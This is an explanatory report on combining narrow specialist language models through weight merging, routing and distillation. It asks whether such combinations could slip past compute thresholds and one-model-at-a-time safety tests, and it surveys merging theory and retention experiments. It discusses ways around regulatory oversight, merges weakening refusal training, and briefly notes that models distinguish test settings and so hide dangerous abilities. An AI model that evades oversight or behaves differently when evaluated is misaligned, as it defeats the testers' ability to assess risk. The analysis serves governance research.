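# Combining narrow specialist AI models into one with broad dangerous capabilities

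## The question and the background it needs

Developers can build a new AI model out of existing ones. They can merge several models into one by doing arithmetic on their stored numbers, put several models behind a dispatcher that picks one for each request, or train a new model on text that older ones produced. These methods cost much less than training a model from scratch. They also create a problem for AI governance, because regulators and safety testers mostly examine one model at a time. Several narrow models might each fall below the threshold for regulatory scrutiny and pass their own tests, while a combination of them has a set of skills that nobody examined.

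### The scenario

The problem is easiest to see under a rule that limits the computation used in training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a rule. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs, and is the usual unit of training compute. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that predate the treaty would have a separate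 limit of 10^23 FLOP.

Such figures are compute thresholds, meaning amounts of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or forbids it. There is no agreed level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training outright above a figure between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's choice is at the strict end. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the aim is to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving most household and personal use alone.

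Suppose a treaty like MIRI's is in force, and a group downloads an open-weight model released before it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using the open-weight ones. The group makes five copies and trains each a little further on a different subject, such as molecular biology, programming or laboratory planning. Each training run stays under 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors don't learn of it. Testers examine the five specialists separately and find nothing alarming. Then the group, or a stranger who finds the five files on a public website, combines them.

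In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "governance gap" for that last step, in which downstream users are free to recombine released weights into mixtures that nobody authorised. They worry about lost safety training and broken licences. The scenario above also raises a concern about what the mixture can do.

### Weights, pretraining, fine-tuning and benchmarks

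A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a long process in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these weights to make the model's mistakes less likely. Large models have billions of weights. Anyone who has the file containing them can run, copy or alter the model, and a developer who has released that file cannot recall it.

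AI models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining trains a network on a huge and varied body of text, producing a base model with general abilities. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen body of data, and produces a specialist when that data comes from one domain. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the two stages use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effect. Fine-tuning typically uses less than one per cent as much compute as pretraining.

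Researchers use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. It also notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. For both reasons, the fact that the scenario's five specialists "passed their tests" is only weak evidence of what they can do or how risky they are.

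### Why regulators count compute

Limits on training compute are meant to limit what AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues say that they would prefer to limit training by the finished system's capabilities, but that no one can confidently predict these before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

Compute is easy to estimate. For an ordinary language model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard approximation

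C ≈ 6 × N × T,

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights in active use and T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. And compute tracks ability reasonably well. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, rest their case for thresholds on scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls in a predictable way as training compute grows. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. A developer can also work out the figure before a run starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it.

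Compute is only a rough indicator of danger, though. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute an even less direct one. Heim and Koessler accept that some models developed with little compute could pose significant risks. They want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) takes the same view in its review of treaty proposals. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less reliable over time, because each year developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

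Heim and Koessler recommend counting pretraining compute but not fine-tuning compute, because fine-tuning uses little compute and other people repeat it many times on the same base model. They also report estimates that improvements made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If those estimates are roughly right, a rule based on pretraining compute can miss much of what happens to a model later, including its combination with other models.

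Fine-tuning and merging take far less compute than pretraining. For a base model with 70 billion weights pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the approximation gives about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone fine-tuning a copy can run about 24 billion tokens through it before reaching 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which MIRI's draft would require approval. Five specialists that each stay below that threshold together use less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP, under one per cent of the compute used to pretrain the base model. Averaging their weights then takes a few hundred billion operations, about ten orders of magnitude below the threshold.

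### Three ways to combine models

Merging creates one model by doing arithmetic on the weights of several others, called its parents. The simplest method averages each weight across the parents. Merging requires every parent's weights but no training data and very little computing power, and the merged model is no larger or slower than a single parent. But the parents have to match. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*, define merging for models with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call a shared base model the most important condition for success. Networks that started from different random weights may do similar jobs with units in different positions, so averaging them can mix unrelated parts. Specialists trained from the same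 base model still have weights close to that model's, so their units correspond.

Routing leaves the specialists unchanged and assigns each piece of work to one of them. The router may be a hand-written rule, a small trained classifier or a person. Routing by request doesn't require the specialists to share a base model or architecture, and it doesn't require their weights if their owners offer them as online services. However, every specialist must remain available. A more tightly integrated form is the mixture of experts, a single network with several expert blocks and a learned router that picks among them for each token. Building one from existing specialists requires their weights, compatible architectures and usually some further training. Yang and colleagues also describe methods that blur the boundary between routing and merging by computing a different merge for each input while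 the model is running.

Distillation needs the least access to the original models but the most work. A developer collects the outputs of one or more teacher models and trains a student on them. The teachers can have any architecture and training history, and their weights can stay secret. The student, however, needs a real training run, and a regulator could in principle count the FLOP it uses. That run can take much less compute than reaching the same level without a teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce results in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, and they suggest assuming a saving of up to about tenfold for model reuse in general. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for hard limits on AI training, would address this by adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

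Developers also use these methods in sequence. For example, when two models have different architectures, developers can distil the first into a new model with the second's architecture, then merge the new model with the second.

### Four claims inside one worry

The worry that harmless specialists add up to a dangerous model contains four claims, and each of them could fail while the others hold.

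One is that the parent models' skills survive combination. A model merged from a biology specialist and a programming specialist should still do biology nearly as well as the first and programming nearly as well as the second. Researchers measure this as retention, which is the combined model's score on a parent's own task divided by that parent's score.

A stronger claim is that the combined model can do things that no parent could. This claim concerns joint tasks, which need skills from different parents at the same time. For example, a mathematics specialist that knows only English cannot read a hard mathematics problem written in Swahili, and a Swahili specialist can read it but cannot solve it. A merged model might pass separate tests of each skill and still fail a problem that needs both.

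The result also has to hold for hazardous work. Nearly all public benchmarks cover tasks such as schoolbook mathematics, coding exercises and general knowledge, and success on them may not carry over to a weapons project or a long computer intrusion. Combining models could also produce a more dangerous model without adding any skill, by weakening the training that taught a parent model to refuse harmful requests. It is easy to mistake evidence of weaker refusals for evidence of greater ability.

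Finally, the rules and tests applied to the parent models have to miss the danger. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, conclude that testing models for misuse one at a time is inadequate, because people can misuse a combination of models even when each one is safe. They kept the models separate, so their finding shows a weakness in the tests but doesn't establish what a merged model can do.

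### Two readings

Merging can be read as a way around compute thresholds, because these apply to training runs and merging involves almost no training. People have already published very large numbers of fine-tuned models to draw on. Song and Zheng write that some merged models have shown capabilities beyond those of the individual fine-tuned models. Pistillo and Villalobos make a similar argument about distillation, in which a developer who starts below the threshold obtains a model as capable as one above it without crossing it. This reading is most persuasive if a dangerous project requires moderate competence in several fields rather than exceptional skill in one, because merging would then supply the missing breadth.

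The opposite reading is that merging gathers existing skills and adds no depth, since averaging weights involves no new data or training. Pistillo and Villalobos report a general view that fine-tuning mostly modulates abilities a base model has from pretraining, though they note an exception in which changing the training objective drastically improved results using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. Yang and colleagues find that merged models fall further behind the separate specialists as the number of tasks grows, partly because of interference, the loss of skill when parents change the same weights in conflicting ways. The arithmetic above also supports this reading, because five specialists from one base model share a single pretraining run, so a merge of them does not have five runs' worth of compute behind it. A merge can also beat all its parents on average over many tasks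 and still lose to the right specialist on every hard one.

Both sides could accept the same measurements of merged models and still disagree, because they picture the dangerous task differently. If the task depends on one very hard step, a merged model can do no better than its strongest parent model, but it may do better if the task requires combining several moderately hard steps.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

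Mathematical theory can give limits, such as the conditions under which two sets of weights can be averaged without much loss of performance. Real models meet the assumptions behind these results only roughly, so the results suggest how real models will behave but don't prove it.

Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes. A researcher can hold the base model, data and size fixed, change only the method of combination, and compare the result with a jointly trained model, which has learned from all the specialists' data together. Training every specialist and the jointly trained model takes a lot of compute, so the models tend to be small.

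Reports from AI companies show whether a method works at full scale, which academic groups cannot test themselves. But companies seldom publish the comparison needed to work out how much of the result came from combining models, and they have commercial reasons to withhold important details. Direct measurements of hazardous knowledge and behaviour come closest to the actual concern, but most use stand-ins because nobody can responsibly test the real hazards.

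Legal texts address the narrower question of what a regulator would count and whose compute is included when one model is made from several. A merge that escapes the count is a problem only if the merged model can do something its parent models could not, and no statute or treaty draft can establish whether it can.

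## Theory: what combining weights can and cannot add

Most merging methods apply a short formula to each weight in turn. These formulas show how a merged model loses skills that the original models had, and why it may miss things that a jointly trained model would learn.

### The formulas

Let θ_0 stand for the full list of the base model's weights, and θ_1, θ_2, …, θ_N for the lists belonging to N parents. Plain averaging is

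θ_merged = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_N) / N,

worked out separately at every position in the list. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, described merging in terms of what fine-tuning had changed. The task vector of parent i is

τ_i = θ_i − θ_0,

so each entry gives the distance and direction in which fine-tuning moved one weight. Task arithmetic adds these vectors to the base:

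θ_merged = θ_0 + λ_1τ_1 + λ_2τ_2 + … + λ_Nτ_N.

The number λ_i sets how much parent i's changes count. Ilharco and colleagues usually gave all the parents the same λ, while *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) states the general form above. Setting every λ_i to 1/N gives the plain average again.

A negative λ subtracts a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The model's share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent. They chose λ by trying several values on held-out examples. Anyone tuning a merge this way needs a test for the skill they want.

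### Interference in a model with two weights

Imagine a model with only two weights and two specialists, A and B, whose task vectors are

τ_A = (0.8, 0.3) and τ_B = (−0.1, 0.5).

Fine-tuning A raised the first weight a lot and the second a little. Fine-tuning B barely changed the first and raised the second. Averaging the two changes gives (0.35, 0.40), which cuts A's change to the first weight from 0.8 to 0.35, even though B hardly affected it. Adding both vectors at full strength (λ = 1) gives (0.7, 0.8), which nearly restores A's change to the first weight but raises the second well above its value in either parent. Adjusting λ to correct one weight also changes the other.

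*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) attributes this kind of interference to two causes. The first occurs when a weight matters to one parent but hardly at all to the others, whose near-zero changes dilute that parent's change. The second is a sign conflict, in which fine-tuning raised a weight in one parent and lowered it in another. Both affect the first weight in the example. Yadav and colleagues found sign conflicts even between two models, and more of them as they added models, up to eleven.

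The method that Yadav and colleagues propose, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero. Specialists that kept only the largest 20 per cent of their changes performed about as well as before.
2. Elect a sign: at each weight, add up the remaining changes from all parents and take the sign of the total.
3. Average those that agree: at each weight, take the mean of the non-zero changes that have the elected sign and ignore the others. Then multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

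In the two-weight example, without trimming and with λ = 1, the changes to the first weight add up to 0.7, so the elected sign is positive and only A's 0.8 counts. Both changes to the second weight are positive, and their mean is 0.4. The merged change is therefore (0.8, 0.4), which preserves all of A's main change and most of B's. If TIES first trims the smaller change from each vector, the result is (0.8, 0.5), which preserves both main changes in full but discards B's −0.1. TIES relies on small changes not mattering, so it would damage a skill that depends on many of them.

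Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete changes at random instead. Their method, DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the surviving entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, nine changes in ten vanish and the tenth becomes ten times as large. The expected value of each change stays the same:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × τ / (1 − p) = τ.

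Each unit in a large network adds up signals from thousands of others, so the random errors largely cancel. Yu and colleagues could delete 90 per cent of the changes in many specialists, and 99 per cent in some large ones, with little loss. The developer then merges the thinned vectors by any other merging rule. At p = 0.9, the surviving changes of two parents overlap at only about one weight in a hundred.

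However, DARE cannot do much about interference on average. Each thinned vector has the same expected value as the original, so their sum has the same expected value as the sum of the originals. The method replaces systematic interference between the parent models with random noise. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, who found that DARE improved task arithmetic by an average of 0.36 per cent on small text-classifying models.

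DARE also fails when the weights have moved far from the base model's. Yu and colleagues tried it on WizardCoder, a coding specialist built on Code Llama, which is the general model Llama 2 trained further on 500 billion tokens of mostly code. WizardCoder's weights often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, compared with less than 0.002 between ordinary specialists and their bases. Deleting a tenth of these differences reduced WizardCoder's score on a coding benchmark from 63.4 per cent to zero. Training a model with 13 billion weights on 500 billion tokens takes about 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP, above the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. Specialists trained below that threshold have probably moved less, which should make them easier to merge.

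Researchers can't easily tell in advance which rule will work best. They often compare task vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is about 0.16 for the two vectors in the example. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) reports values between 0.06 and 0.10 for two AI agents trained on easier and harder tasks from one benchmark, and found that TIES behaved almost like plain averaging. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) compared five rules on adapters, which are compact sets of weight changes stored apart from the base model. TIES, alone or combined with DARE, destroyed more of the parents' behaviour than simple addition did. Overlap between task vectors isn't enough to predict whether a method will work. The method in *Joint Null-Space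 Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) does not carry over from image models to a language model, although the task vectors overlap by similar amounts in both.

### Why the parents need a common base

All these formulas assume that a given position in one parent's list of weights does the same job as that position in another's. To see when this holds, researchers examine the straight line between two models,

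θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B,

where α runs from 0 (model A) to 1 (model B) and the plain average lies at α = 0.5. At each point on the line they measure the loss, a number that is higher the more the model errs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, define the loss barrier as the highest loss along the line minus the mean loss of its two ends. When the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and averaging them does little damage. In earlier work that Yadav and colleagues recount, networks that shared part of their training could be joined in this way without losing accuracy, while networks with entirely separate training could fail catastrophically.

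A bound that Song and Zheng give in their survey helps explain the difference:

loss of the average − mean loss of the parents ≤ (K / 8) × ‖θ_A − θ_B‖².

K is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, and ‖θ_A − θ_B‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights. Fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so specialists from the same base lie close together and the right-hand side is small. In *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) trained specialists separately on mathematics, code and other subjects from one base with 8 billion weights, and found that the loss curves in similar ways around each one. They think this is why simple averaging works as well as it does.

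The bound is weaker than it seems because it compares the merged model with the mean performance of its parents. If A has mastered mathematics and B has not, that mean is halfway between the two, so the merged model can satisfy the bound and still lose half of A's advantage.

Averaging the weights of separately pretrained models can also fail because the models may order their units differently. In network A, the first hidden unit carries the input x and the second carries y. The output is the first unit minus the second, or x − y. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it subtracts the first from the second and also computes x − y. Averaging the two networks' weights cancels the +1 and −1 leading from each unit to the output, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

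This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer with n units has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and a network with L such layers has (n!)^L. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements for a simple three-layer network with 512 units per layer. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid the problem because fine-tuning leaves the units in place.

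Git Re-Basin tries to repair the mismatch by reordering one network's units until they line up with the other's. Its fastest version runs in seconds and needs no data because it compares only the weights. On CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, Git Re-Basin entirely removed the barrier between separately trained networks when they had wide layers. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it reduced the barrier by 67 per cent. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two networks on lopsided halves of a dataset and merged them. The merged network had a lower loss on the combined data than either parent, but its accuracy was no better, and it did not match a network trained on all the data.

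The procedure becomes less reliable with more than two models. It moves each network towards the mean of the others, and *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean may itself perform poorly. The paper proposes merging the models in pairs over several rounds instead. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers far smaller than a modern language model.

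The common-base requirement matters for compute thresholds because it rules out the simplest way to combine small training runs into the equivalent of a large one. A group cannot pretrain ten language models from scratch with 10^23 FLOP each, average them, and expect the result to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Averaging works best on specialists trained from one base model, and those all inherit the same pretraining run.

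Merging that alternates with training is an exception. Several participants can each train a copy of the same model, average the copies, and start the next round from the average, so the work of all the participants accumulates. Song and Zheng describe one such method, ColD Fusion, as a way to keep improving a base model while participants keep their data private. But this procedure amounts to a single training run spread over several sites, and the group must keep training for as long as it wants the model to improve.

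### The reach argument

A jointly trained model starts from the same base as the specialists and is trained the same way, by moving the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. On the first step, the best direction for A's and B's data combined is the sum of the best directions for each. If training stopped after that step, adding the two task vectors would reproduce the jointly trained model exactly.

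After that, specialist A takes its second step from the point its own data led to, while the joint model takes its second step from a point shaped by both sets of data. Over many steps, joint training can produce changes that suit both subjects together and that neither specialist's training would produce alone. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which tests theories of merging on a model that makes decisions in a single pass, notes that the match with joint training is exact only for one pass through the data in a single batch. After four passes in small batches, joint training finished 68 points ahead of an average of four specialists in one run and 65 ahead in another.

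The reach argument expresses this divergence in terms of geometry. Every merge by task arithmetic equals the base plus a multiple of each task vector (τ_1, τ_2, and so on). The set of all sums of such multiples is called the span of the task vectors. Someone merging five specialists can choose only five numbers, whereas joint training can adjust each weight of a 70-billion-weight model independently.

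Suppose the earlier example had a third weight, so that τ_A = (0.8, 0.3, 0) and τ_B = (−0.1, 0.5, 0), and that joint training produced the change (0.7, 0.7, 0.6). No choice of λ_A and λ_B moves the third weight. If solving a joint task depends on changing that weight, task arithmetic will not produce the change. The missing part of the change can be large in real models. Zhou and Rodolà tried one pair of adapters on each of two base models, and the best combination captured 37 per cent of the squared length of the jointly trained change on the first model and 30 per cent on the second.

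A better merging rule can reduce interference, because the parents already contain the useful changes and the rule only has to preserve them. Limited reach needs a different remedy, because a change outside the span is missing from the start. TIES and DARE treat each weight separately, so their results can fall outside the span, but they would still keep the third weight at its base value because no parent moved it. This last limit is less strict than the example suggests, since fine-tuning all of a model's weights usually moves nearly every one a little.

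Joint training doesn't always add capabilities beyond those of a merge. McClendon merged two specialists, each trained on one difficulty level, and the merge completed as many tasks as an agent trained on both levels together. But the specialists did the same kind of work, which probably left few connections for joint training to add. Molecular biology and programming have less in common, so a task that needs both may depend more on what lies outside the span.

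### Where the argument stops

The reach argument limits the weights that a merge can have, but it does not directly limit the merged model's behaviour. Many sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, as the example with the swapped units showed. A merge that cannot reproduce the jointly trained model's weights may therefore still do the joint task in some other way.

Networks are also nonlinear in their weights, because later layers multiply what earlier layers produce. Take a chain of two weights, u and v, whose output is u × v × x for an input x. In the base model both weights are zero. Specialist A has u = 1 and v = 0, and specialist B has u = 0 and v = 1, so both output zero for every input. Adding their task vectors gives u = 1 and v = 1, and the merged model outputs x. It lies inside the span but does something neither parent can do. The example is contrived, since ordinary training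 would have no reason to raise u while v stayed at zero, but it rules out a general proof that linear merges create no new abilities.

In practice these effects may be small. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), the internal activations of a model with two added task vectors are roughly the sum of the activations in two models with one vector each. If so, merging mostly adds the two specialists' processing together, and the interaction between them changes the result only slightly.

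Ilharco and colleagues obtained a modest new skill inside the span. They wanted a model that could tell positive from negative reviews on Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, without using labelled Yelp reviews. They took the task vector of a model trained to judge Amazon reviews, added the vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracted the vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text. For a mid-sized model, this raised accuracy from 92.3 to 93.0 per cent, compared with 93.4 per cent for a model trained directly on labelled Yelp reviews. With Amazon as the target, accuracy rose from 90.8 to 92.7 per cent. The skill was new only in a narrow sense, because judging Yelp reviews is close to judging Amazon reviews.

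Theory is least informative about the tasks that matter most here, those that combine the specialists' skills. Yang and colleagues describe a condition for clean merging called weight disentanglement, under which each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on its own kind of input. Under this condition, a model merged from a mathematics specialist and a Swahili specialist would handle English mathematics like the first and ordinary Swahili like the second. The condition doesn't determine how the merged model would handle a mathematics problem written in Swahili, which arguably belongs to both kinds of input or to neither.

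A language model may get around this difficulty by writing out intermediate results. It can translate the problem into English and then solve the translation, using one skill after the other. The merged model then only has to retain both skills and apply them in the right order, so the two sets of weight changes don't have to interact in any new way.

### A task with three steps

Merging can give a model more breadth without giving it more depth. Suppose a project has three steps, each from a different field, and three parent models each specialise in a different step. Each parent succeeds at its own step with probability 0.9 and at each of the others with probability 0.2. If success at one step doesn't change the odds at another, a model's chance of completing the project is the product of its probabilities for the three steps.

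| System | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.6% |
| Merge with 90% retention | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Lossless routing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 73% |
| Merge, when no parent can do step 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 1.3% |
| Lossless routing, when no parent can do step 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.6% |

The merged model is worse than the right specialist at every step, but it is about fifteen times as likely as any one parent to finish the project. A tester who relied on benchmarks for single steps would miss this advantage, because the merged model would score below the specialist on each one. If there is a step that none of the parents can do, though, combining them achieves very little, no matter how well the method preserves their skills.

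The gap between a merge and a single parent widens with more steps. With five parents and five steps, a single parent finishes 0.14 per cent of the time, and a merge with 90 per cent retention finishes about 35 per cent of the time. But retention tends to fall as parents are added, and at 70 per cent retention the five-parent merge finishes about 10 per cent of the time.

The steps of a real project are unlikely to be independent. A model that misunderstands the goal may fail at all three, which concentrates the failures in fewer attempts and leaves more attempts that succeed at every step. A model may also complete the first step in a way that makes the second harder. If the probabilities for the individual steps are right, such links can change the totals only within limits. The merge fails at each step 19 per cent of the time, so it completes at least 43 per cent of projects, even if no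 two failures occur in the same project, and at most 81 per cent. A single parent completes at most 20 per cent. A system that succeeds at any one step only 2 per cent of the time can complete at most 2 per cent of projects.

The step probabilities are less certain than the table implies. Benchmarks usually give a model clean inputs, whereas a model working through a project builds on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Retention may also differ between skills. Zhou and Rodolà found that two behaviours of the same parent faded at different rates in one merge. If the merge in the table retained 90 per cent on two steps but only 40 per cent on the third, its chance of finishing would drop from 53 to about 24 per cent.

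Retries help the weaker systems most. If a user can check each step and try it again, at least one of five independent attempts at a step with a 0.2 chance will succeed about 67 per cent of the time, and a single parent model would finish roughly 45 per cent of projects. With a hundred attempts, even the 0.02 step would succeed about 87 per cent of the time. So combining models helps most where checking is slow or expensive, as it often is in laboratory work.

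A person can also separate the steps of the project in the table, so someone with all three parents could give each step to the right one. This is what lossless routing means here, and a mixture of experts routes each token in a similar way. For such a project, merging adds convenience but no ability. It could add ability when a single step needs two parents' skills at once, because then no single parent is the right choice. But the figure of 0.81 doesn't apply to that step, because it came from one parent's success rate and a retention figure, and neither parent's score on its own subject shows how well a merged model will use both skills together.

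## Experiments on skills the parents already have

The three-step example assumed 90 per cent retention. In experiments with a strong base model, retention is usually between 80 and 100 per cent, but with a weaker base and many parents it can fall below 40 per cent. It is harder to say whether a merged model outperforms its parents, because the answer depends on which parent it is compared with.

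### Model size, base model and number of parents

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of model sizes, using versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They fine-tuned a specialist for each of eight kinds of task, including summarising articles, judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. They then merged two, four, six or eight specialists at a time by four methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES (also developed by a team Prateek Yadav led), and DARE combined with TIES. With three random selections of parents for each setting, this came to 384 merges.

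Half of the specialists started from the pretrained PaLM 2 model, and half from an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained on many examples of instructions with good responses. The table gives retention under task arithmetic, in per cent, and the score of a jointly trained model on the same scale.

| Weights | Pretrained base, 2 parents | Pretrained base, 8 parents | Instruction-tuned base, 2 parents | Instruction-tuned base, 8 parents | Joint training, instruction-tuned base, 8 tasks |
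|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66 | 39 | 91 | 86 | 96 |
| 8 billion | 68 | 42 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| 24 billion | 72 | 46 | 96 | 92 | 98 |
| 64 billion | 80 | 67 | 100 | 93 | 99 |

Larger models merged better, and so did models with an instruction-tuned base. Going from two parents to eight lowered retention by 13 to 27 points with the pretrained base, but by only 4 to 7 points with the instruction-tuned one. With the largest instruction-tuned models, retention fell from 100 per cent for two parents to 91 for four, and then hardly changed. The scenario's five specialists resemble these models, with a base of 70 billion weights, so assuming 90 per cent retention looks reasonable for everyday language tasks.

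Part of the instruction-tuned base's advantage may come from how retention is measured. Retention counts everything a merged model can do on a test, including what the base model could already do. If the base scores 70 and the specialist 100, a merged model that lost everything the specialist had learned would still have 70 per cent retention. Yadav and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the instruction tuning, which reduces this effect but can't remove it, because instruction tuning also helps with unfamiliar tasks.

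The merging method mattered little for the largest models. With 64 billion weights, an instruction-tuned base and eight parents, all four methods retained 93 per cent. The method mattered more at 24 billion weights, where plain averaging retained 77 per cent and task arithmetic 92. If the result at 64 billion holds for other large models, someone without much expertise could merge them by averaging their weights.

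Joint training beat merging on the specialists' own tasks in almost every setting. On tasks that none of the specialists had trained for, merging sometimes did better. The merge of eight instruction-tuned models with 64 billion weights scored 9 per cent above its base on such tasks, compared with 5 per cent for joint training. With the pretrained base, however, joint training scored 72 per cent above the base, compared with 35 per cent for the merge.

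### Five specialists against a jointly trained model

Mahdavinia and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the scenario, though with a much smaller model. Their five specialists all came from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights. Each was trained on a different part of Tulu 3, a public collection of training examples. The parts covered mathematics, code, knowledge recall, general instructions, and precise instructions such as a length limit. For comparison, they used a model trained on all of Tulu 3.

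Their merging method, OTA, resembles TIES but doesn't simply keep the largest changes. It gives the change Δw in each weight the score

s = (Δw)² × v,

where v is a running average of the squared gradient, a quantity that common training software stores anyway. A high v means that the loss is sensitive to that weight, so a small change in a sensitive weight can outrank a large change in an insensitive one. OTA returns the low-scoring weights to their base values. It then averages the remaining changes, giving more say to the parents for which the weight is sensitive.

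OTA's average score across five skills was 0.582 on a scale from 0 to 1. TIES scored 0.565, plain averaging 0.551 and DARE 0.417, while the jointly trained model reached 0.605. Most of OTA's gain came from discarding unimportant changes. Without that step, its score fell to 0.536, below plain averaging.

Retention varied by skill. The OTA merge retained 94 per cent of the mathematics specialist's score, 93 per cent of the precise-instruction specialist's and 102 per cent of the coding specialist's. Plain averaging retained 86, 85 and 94 per cent. The jointly trained model reached 98 per cent in mathematics, matched the specialist on precise instructions, and beat the coding specialist by 9 per cent. Mahdavinia and colleagues suggest that coding benefits most from training on other subjects, which separately trained specialists don't receive.

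These figures are lower when they measure only how much of the specialist's lead over the other parents survived. On the mathematics tests, the mathematics specialist averaged 0.537, and the next best of the five averaged 0.397 without any special training in the subject. The OTA merge, at 0.504, kept 77 per cent of that lead, and plain averaging, at 0.459, kept 45 per cent. For precise instructions, the OTA merge kept 70 per cent and plain averaging 41 per cent. A merge can therefore have a high retention figure and still lose half of a parent's lead.

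A stranger who downloaded five finished models would probably get worse results than OTA did, because developers who release weights usually don't release v. Mahdavinia and colleagues showed that a much smaller, compressed version of v works nearly as well (0.571), but someone still has to save and share it. They also tuned the share of changes to keep separately for each specialist. When all five specialists used the same share, neither OTA nor TIES did better than plain averaging.

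### Which parent a merge has to beat

The same experiment shows why "the merge beats its parents" can mean several things. The following comparison uses the scores that Mahdavinia and colleagues report for each specialist on each test.

| System | Average over five skills |
|---|---|
| Mean of the five specialists | 0.448 |
| Best all-round specialist (precise instructions) | 0.538 |
| Merge by plain averaging | 0.551 |
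| Merge by OTA | 0.582 |
| Best specialist for each skill | 0.594 |
| Jointly trained model | 0.605 |

Both merges easily beat the typical parent. They also beat the best all-round parent, though plain averaging did so only narrowly. Neither did as well as using the right specialist for each skill. This last comparison is the relevant one for a safety tester, who will already have examined each specialist in its own field. A merge that is worse than the right specialist in every field would raise no new concern about any single skill.

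The mean parent is a low baseline because narrow training often damages a model's other skills. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) measured this damage in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, a study at Dialpad, which sells business phone and customer-support software. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B to decide how a chatbot should respond to customers. The specialist scored 42.3 on that task, but its score for summarising dialogues fell from 38.2 to 14.4. A merge of several such specialists can have a higher average score across tasks than any of them mainly because it undoes some of this damage.

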